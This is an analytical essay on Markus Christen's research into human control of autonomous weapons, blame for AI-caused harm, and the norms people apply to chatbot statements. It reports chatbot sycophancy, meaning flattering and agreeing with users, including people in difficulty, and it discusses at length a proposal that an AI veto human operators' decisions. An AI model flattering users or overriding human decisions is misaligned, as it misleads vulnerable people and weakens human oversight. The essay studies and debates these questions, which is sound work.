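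The participants were also not trained operators. Real accidents are a better guide to how trained operators perform. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, describe the American Patriot missile system, which has fired on friendly forces. The US Army admitted after an investigation that its training standards were inadequate and that operators commonly lost track of what was in the air. People who only monitor a system get out of practice, trust it too much and then have to step in without knowing what has gone wrong. Tsamados and colleagues think supervision suits today's large, general-purpose models even less well, because people instruct these models continually and in countless ways. They would rather treat the person and the machine as a team.

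### Should the AI supervise the human?

Christen, Burri and colleagues (2023), in *Who is controlling whom?*, drew a more radical conclusion from the two experiments. Theirs is an opinion paper, and one of its four authors, Pascal Vörös, worked at armasuisse. They separate two levels of a security mission. At the level of oversight someone chooses the tactics, and at the operative level someone carries out the tasks. Either role can go to a person or to an AI, which gives four configurations:

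- A human oversees a human. This is the traditional chain of command.
- A human oversees an AI. This is the case that meaningful human control is about.
- An AI oversees a human, by giving advice and by vetoing decisions.
- An AI oversees an AI. In 2023 they thought this a distant possibility and set it aside.

They object to human oversight of an AI partly because people predict machines badly and partly because it may be unfair. If the machine works too fast for its supervisor to follow, she may take the blame for mistakes she could hardly have caught. Christen had already warned at a workshop in November 2022 that people could become "moral scapegoats" for AI systems, according to the UZH Digital Society Initiative. Linda Eggert, a philosopher at Oxford, was sceptical about meaningful human control for other reasons. She doubted that it answers critics who say that autonomous weapons cannot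 comply with the law, violate human dignity and create responsibility gaps.

Christen and colleagues therefore propose reversing the roles in some missions, so that the person decides first and the AI steps in if it detects signs of stress or a clear mistake. They illustrate this with the terrorist's drone. Under human oversight, the AI picks a park as the crash site because few people are there. The supervisor, in a hurry, lets the choice stand, and many children die because a kindergarten is holding its garden party in the park. Under AI oversight, the operator looks at who is in the park and chooses another site, where more people are likely to die. The AI recommends the park, but the operator makes the final moral choice and is responsible for it whichever site she picks.

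The comparison is unfair because only the second operator gets to look at the park. A human supervisor with the same time and camera could have vetoed the AI's choice. And if the second operator defers to the AI's recommendation, the children still die and she takes the blame for following a machine, which is the scapegoating the proposal is meant to prevent.

If the AI's veto is final, the AI has made the decision and the responsibility gap returns. If the operator can override it, the veto is only strong advice. Christen and colleagues say that before anyone adopts the arrangement, someone must settle when people may override a veto. They set three other conditions: the AI must predict human mistakes at least as well as people do, there must be clear protocols for acting on its recommendations, and its supervision must reduce the operator's stress. The lunar-lander study tested how well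 people predict pilots, not how well an AI does, so it doesn't show whether an AI can meet the condition on prediction. The drone study gives some reason to doubt that changing who decides first will change whom people hold responsible.

### Whom people blame for a war crime

John Danaher suggested in 2016 that responsibility gaps would lead to retribution gaps, in which people want someone punished for harm a machine caused but nobody deserves the punishment. He added to Sparrow's argument the psychological claim that people who see harm want to find and punish a culprit. If nobody deserves the blame, they may pick the wrong target, and manufacturers or armies could steer them towards blaming the machine. Courts that rightly refused to punish anybody might lose the public's trust.

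Markus Kneer, a philosopher now at the University of Graz, and Christen tested the psychological claim by turning Sparrow's case into a survey. They recruited 398 people through online work platforms and analysed the answers of 307 (103 in the US, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany). They excluded anyone who failed an attention test, answered the first main question in under fifteen seconds or was not a native speaker. In the story, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, and the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. Participants were randomly assigned to read about either Woods, an experienced human pilot, or EMEX2, an AI "fully capable of taking its own decisions". They rated on seven-point scales how wrong the bombing was, and how far the pilot and the general were causally and then morally responsible for it.

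They judged the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. The table gives the differences in their judgments of moral responsibility as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Moral responsibility | All | US | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot (higher for the human) | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
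| Commander (higher if he sent the AI) | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Both together (no significant difference) | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

The sample and the country figures for pilot and commander are the same in the published text as in the draft that Kneer and Christen (2023) circulated under the same title. The figures for all countries and for the two men together come from the draft's charts. Kneer and Christen also calculate in the draft that the study had a better than 99 per cent chance of detecting a joint difference of 0.5. A medium-sized change in total blame is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible, and the German figure came close to significance.

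These participants rated the AI's responsibility above the middle of the scale overall and in the US and Germany, and at about the middle in Japan, contrary to Sparrow's claim that people "typically baulk" at holding a robot morally responsible. Kneer and Christen don't know whether participants credited the AI with malice or recklessness, or were using a convenient way of talking about a complicated machine.

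Kneer and Christen contradict themselves about the commander. Participants blamed the general more for sending the AI than for sending Woods, and in the US and Germany they clearly held him responsible only when he had sent the AI. Kneer and Christen report this correctly in one part of their discussion. The draft's abstract, however, says that people "partially exculpate human agents" who work with autonomous systems, and another part of the discussion applies this to people higher up the chain of command. Both of the discussion's statements remain in the published version.

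People don't excuse a commander for using an AI when he is compared with one who used a person, which is the comparison that tests the claim about excuses. The claim is partly true on another reading, because the general who sent the AI got less blame than Woods did for dropping the bomb himself, so some of the blame that a human pilot would have borne went to a machine. But the general ordered an attack on a factory and Woods killed prisoners, so nobody would expect them to be equally guilty. Kneer and Christen cite an experiment by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl in which superiors escaped punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to people. They call its results consistent with their own, though on this point the results seem to conflict with theirs.

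The survey also asked about responsibility but not punishment, so it supports less than its title suggests. Someone can consider a general fully responsible without wanting him to suffer. Even according to the draft, the evidence for innate retributive feelings is mixed. Kraaijeveld (2020), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, also questions whether we can infer what anyone ought to do about people's disposition to blame from the disposition itself.

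Still, the result matters for policy, because if people will blame a machine, an army with something to hide has a reason to encourage them. Kneer and Christen also raise the opposite worry, that people may get so used to harm without culprits that they stop blaming those who deserve it. It is uncertain how widely any of this applies, since they used one story in three rich, industrialised democracies.

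### Does anyone deserve the blame?

No survey can answer that, because EMEX2 would still be a machine that cannot suffer even if everybody in Germany blamed it. But surveys can test the psychological claims in philosophers' arguments, and this one counts against Sparrow's guess about robots.

Several philosophers, including Susanne Burri, Johannes Himmelreich, Peter Königs and Daniel Tigard, deny that responsibility gaps exist. Sven Nyholm's version of this reply fits the survey best. He argues that people who work with machines often supervise them, and that supervisors can be responsible for harm done by the people or AI systems under them. On this view, the participants who blamed the general more for sending EMEX2 were right. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that gaps may arise but hold that the benefits of the technology can outweigh them.

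Nyholm's reply seems strong against the case as Sparrow tells it. A commander who sends an unpredictable machine into battle is more like a driver who knew her wheel was loose than the one who had her car checked. But the reply may not close the gap completely, because recklessness is a lesser wrong than deliberately killing prisoners. If the general is guilty only of recklessness, nobody bears the rest of the blame that Woods would have deserved. The two sides' real disagreement is over whether that is a problem or simply what happens when nobody intended a killing.

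Wood's article, *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that people can control a weapon even when nobody can intervene once it is on its way. A commander can limit beforehand where it goes, for how long and what it may attack. Wood compares this with a thermostat, which adjusts the heating by itself but remains under the control of whoever set it. He says a weapon used this way extends its user's will, unlike a system to which people hand over the decision itself. On this view, General Smith should have sent a machine that could attack only the factory, and he is to blame if he didn't. The argument works best for machines whose limits hold. Wood assumes that autonomous systems are not agents and do not really decide anything, whereas Sparrow stipulates that the aircraft in his case does, so they are partly discussing different machines.

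In UN talks on autonomous weapons, the term "context-appropriate human judgment and control" has replaced "meaningful human control". Wood suspects that some states found the older term too political, and he sees no change in the underlying idea.

Other researchers are trying to make control measurable. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) divide control into subjective, normative and moral control, and tested their measures on teams of people and AI systems that sorted patients in a simulated pandemic. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, studied an arrangement closer to Christen's reversal, in which software allocates the moral decisions in a firefighting team. They recommend that the software involve people more and explain the possible consequences. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, examined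 how software that helps overseers affects their moral responsibility.

Kneer has also continued to work on the question. Bauer (2026), in *Talk*, announced a lecture in Rome on 20 March 2026 in which Kneer would present new data on whether tighter control, such as keeping a person "in the loop" rather than merely "on the loop", can prevent responsibility gaps.

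## What does Christen say about AI in public?

Christen's newest public statement on AI is a column titled *Mit Chatbots reden* ("Talking with Chatbots"), which he published with the Swiss IT news outlet Inside IT on 7 December 2026. Drawing on his research with Kneer into how people judge what chatbots tell them, he asks whether people expect a chatbot's answers to be true or only well founded.

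The research belongs to NIHAI, a project on norms in conversations between people and AI that Kneer leads from Graz. The University of Graz's *Norms of Assertion in linguistic Human-AI Interaction* lists Christen, Mihaela Constantinescu of Bucharest and Izabela Skoczeń of the Jagiellonian University as the other three principal investigators. The project runs from 2025 to 2028, according to the University of Zurich's page on it. The team wants to learn what people across languages and cultures expect of AI, and then to write rules on what language models should and should not say, according to HERA's *NIHAI*.

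### Four norms and a boarding gate

A norm of assertion is a rule about when a speaker may state something. Christen sets out four that philosophers discuss. Under the knowledge norm, you may state only what you know; under the truth norm, only what is true; under the justification norm, only what you have good reasons for; and under the belief norm, only what you sincerely believe.

An ordinary true statement satisfies all four norms, so researchers need cases that satisfy some and violate others. The University of Graz describes a preliminary NIHAI study of such cases with more than 3,000 participants. Participants imagined asking at an airport counter which gate their flight to Paris left from and hearing "Gate 42". The story had four versions.

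| The person at the counter | True? | Good reasons? | Known? | Did most participants accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| guesses and is wrong | no | no | no | no |
| names the usual gate and is wrong | no | yes | no | yes |
| guesses and happens to be right | yes | no | no | no |
| knows the gate | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Participants accepted exactly the answers for which the person had good reasons, as the justification norm predicts. Christen explains that everyone knows people make mistakes, so we don't reproach someone for a careful, sincere statement that turns out to be false.

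Kneer reports that when a chatbot gave the answer, people counted the exchange as successful only if the information was correct. Christen writes more cautiously that early studies suggest people hold chatbots to the truth norm in certain situations. He finds this remarkable because most people presumably know that language models sometimes "hallucinate", or state falsehoods with great confidence. He doesn't name the studies, but the Graz study is probably one of them.

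The size of the difference is not public. The University of Graz gives no percentages, and HERA lists the project's studies comparing chatbots with human speakers as papers in preparation.

The public evidence also doesn't establish that the stricter norm is truth. Under the truth norm, a chatbot that guesses the right gate has done nothing wrong, while under the knowledge norm it should not have named it. Kneer's account leaves out how people judged a chatbot's lucky guess. In the abstract of a talk in Porto, *Norms in Human-AI Assertion* (Instituto de Filosofia, 2025), he claims only that "a more stringent norm" seems to apply. If users want truth, developers should reward every correct answer, but if users want knowledge, developers should train the model to admit when it is guessing.

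The wording of the question is also a problem, because participants judged whether communication had succeeded, whereas a norm of assertion concerns whether someone was entitled to speak. They may have judged the chatbot as they would a departure board, which fails when it shows the wrong gate but doesn't break a rule of conversation.

Some philosophers also dispute Christen's starting point, that people require one another's statements only to be justified. In *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification* (2021), John Turri defends the view that statements between people should be true. An earlier finding had supported this view, but critics attributed it to the test story, which mentioned that the speaker's evidence was fallible. Turri ran the experiment with and without that remark and found no difference in whether participants thought the speaker could make the statement. His second experiment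 provided evidence against the claim that people ignore truth when they judge whether a statement is justified.

On the other side, *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan* (Kneer, 2021) reported the largest cross-cultural study of the question up to then, and Kneer was still defending the justification norm in 2025. If Turri is right, truth matters between people too, and Christen's contrast is too sharp. That alone wouldn't explain the Graz result, because people there judged a clerk and a chatbot differently for the same kind of mistake.

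### When users want something other than truth

Christen does not extend the finding to every conversation. Someone who uses a chatbot for fictional role-play, for example, hardly expects factual accuracy. People who ask for advice often want to hear that they are right, and chatbots encourage this through sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users. Christen thinks this can be a problem when someone uses a chatbot as a kind of psychotherapist, because a person in difficulty may need to hear unwelcome truths.

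Chatbot makers have had to deal with the same tendency. The Oxford Internet Institute notes that public concern led some companies, including OpenAI, to withdraw changes that had made their chatbots more agreeable. Its researchers found that chatbots trained to be friendlier are more likely to make mistakes.

It is less certain that users want flattery. *Designed to Agree*, in the newsletter Tech and Social Cohesion, reports on a Collective Intelligence Project survey of more than 2,000 people in 70 countries, 77 per cent of whom wished that AI did a better job of offering other viewpoints and corrective information. The survey doesn't refute Christen, because people may want correction in general and still enjoy agreement about their own quarrel with a sister. But it gives companies less of an excuse for building chatbots that flatter.

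Ben Tappin raises a different objection to such warnings in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, arguing that a chatbot's effect depends on what its user would have done without it. Researchers who compare a chatbot with anonymous strangers on Reddit may find it sycophantic and harmful, but the same chatbot may look harmless or even helpful compared with a sympathetic spouse or with brooding alone. Christen implicitly compares the chatbot with someone who would tell the user unpleasant truths. A good therapist would do that, but many people who confide in a chatbot may not have one.

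Christen's research supports his broader point that people's expectations of AI depend on how it is used. In a preprint with Kneer and Loi, *Trust and Responsibility in Human-AI Interaction*, he compared people's trust in an AI with their trust in a human expert of equal ability. How well people calibrated their trust differed significantly between domains, according to HERA. The NIHAI team also plans to track how judgments change with the chatbot's role, the model's complexity and the stakes.

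### A speaker with nothing to lose

Christen's next explanation is that a chatbot has no personal reputation or relationship to protect, whereas people who knowingly say false things risk their reputation, other people's trust or a friendship.

He supports this with a recent study he and his colleagues did with students at the University of Zurich. They found that people judge a chatbot's statements much as they judge those of a person who has nothing to lose in the conversation. He infers that our expectations depend partly on how accountable we think a speaker is for what they say. Inside IT is the only source for this study, and Christen gives no sample size, questions or figures.

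He also doesn't report whether people were stricter or more lenient towards speakers with nothing to lose. People might demand truth from such a speaker, because reasons are worth less when the speaker risks nothing by inventing them, or they might expect less. Only the first possibility would explain why people hold chatbots to a stricter standard than an airport clerk.

The philosophers Butlin and Viebahn go further than Christen and doubt that chatbots can assert anything. Williams and Bayne discuss their argument in *Chatting with Bots* (2024). Butlin and Viebahn hold that a speaker can make assertions only if others can sanction it for breaking the norms. They accept that users can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and that some chatbots may be sensitive to this because developers adjust them according to human ratings of their answers. But they argue that even advanced chatbots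 fail a further condition concerning loss of credibility.

Those concessions make Christen's contrast less clear. A chatbot has a track record even if it doesn't care about it, and the company that sells it has a lot to lose. Other members of the NIHAI project have made a similar point. According to HERA's summary, Voinea and colleagues argued in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026) that companies can be responsible when chatbot use contributes to harm, because they keep meaningful control after release. Participants in the drone experiment also held the AI's seller more responsible than the AI. Christen could reply that a single lie can end a friendship, whereas a company's reputation rarely depends on one answer.

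### Are chatbots just text generators?

Near the end of the column, Christen asks whether people see chatbots as partners in communication. He mentions unnamed recent studies in which most users credited chatbots with a minimal degree of consciousness but became less sure when researchers asked them directly. Technically, he writes, chatbots are still text generators that produce answers from statistical associations. He says this usually works astonishingly well but sometimes doesn't, and he thinks it limits what anyone can demand of them.

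This correctly describes how a language model produces words, but it leaves out much of what shapes the answers of a 2026 chatbot. One example is training on human ratings, and one of NIHAI's own studies examines how that training relates to norms of assertion. Many chatbots can also search the web, run a program and check the result before they reply. If a chatbot looks up Gate 42 in the airport's live data, its answer is as well founded as that of the clerk who does the same.

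Models also seem to have learned a lot about when people may say things. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) describes tests of several models on what a speaker called Robin may say in various situations. In one situation, Robin has engineering evidence that a skywalk is safe but doesn't believe it. A strict belief norm would forbid her to say that it is safe, while the justification norm would allow it. Every model treated the statement as acceptable except one, whose result was undetermined when it answered without reasoning first. Across the tests, only one model, also answering without reasoning, came closest to a rule that lets speakers say anything true. So the patterns the models have learned include rules about evidence as well as facts. However, the experiment measured how models assess what Robin may say, so it doesn't show whether they follow these rules themselves.

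Another study from his university gives Christen some support. The researchers compared how language models and people justify their answers to political questions, according to Netzwoche's *Sprachmodelle klingen schlüssig* (2026). Most of the models' answers seemed coherent but didn't follow the same patterns of justification as people's. This could be a reason to hold chatbots to a standard of truth. People who accept a friend's honest mistake rely on some sense of how the friend reasons, and that sense may mislead them when the speaker is a machine.

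The fact that a chatbot generates text statistically doesn't settle what people may demand of it, either. Travellers rightly expect a departure board to be correct, though it understands nothing. If a company offers a chatbot as a source of information, the way it generates text may be a reason to demand more checking from the company rather than to expect less of the chatbot. Surveys alone can't settle this, because people may expect more than any developer can deliver, or less than they should.

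### Calls for debate since 2018

In 2018 Christen told the University of Zurich's journal that digitalisation was primarily a societal rather than a technological issue, and that it was time for a debate about how people and autonomous technology interact. Stöcklin reports in *Difficult to Pigeonhole* that this debate was most pressing for autonomous weapons, which might one day decide for themselves whether to kill. Such weapons raised the question of whether people could delegate moral responsibility for life and death to systems they had built. Christen thought robots in general raised similar questions, though with less drastic consequences.

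In a 2022 column for Inside IT, Christen wrote that Switzerland urgently needed to discuss which cyberattacks to expect and how much collateral damage to accept, according to the Digital Society Initiative's *Cyber defence*. He opposed "hack backs", in which the victim of a cyberattack or its government breaks into the attacker's systems, and wanted defined processes instead. He argued that a military view of cyber defence obscures the problem, that the legal basis for state intervention was unclear, and that Switzerland lacked the know-how.

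The last two reasons are weak grounds for a permanent ban, because parliament can write a law and the state can train specialists. His worry about collateral damage would remain even then. It also applies to the emergency team in his 2020 book, which shuts down attackers' payment servers, so defined processes would have to cover those shutdowns too.

In 2024, Christen wrote a column about public attitudes to AI. Its title, listed in the Digital Society Initiative's *Our DSI Insights 2024*, translates as "ChatGPT increases scepticism about AI – but people don't want to do without it after all".

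Over these years Christen moved from asking what machines may decide to measuring what people expect of them. He also became more open to delegating decisions to machines. In 2018 he raised delegation as a worry, but by 2023 he and his colleagues were proposing that an AI supervise some human decisions, though in their main example a person still makes the final moral choice.

A call for debate is hard to object to, but it is weak because it commits nobody to a policy. People may also debate at length without coming closer to agreement. In October 2026, Netzwoche's *Wie Bevölkerung, Unternehmen und Politik die KI-Zukunft gestalten können* (2026) reported that large parts of the population rejected a future with AI everywhere while companies were reorganising around it. The outlet asked Karsten Donnay, professor of digital democracy at the University of Zurich, how to reconcile the two visions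 and what part politics should play. This conflict supports Christen's claim that digitalisation is a societal issue, but after eight years, proposals about who should decide are also needed.
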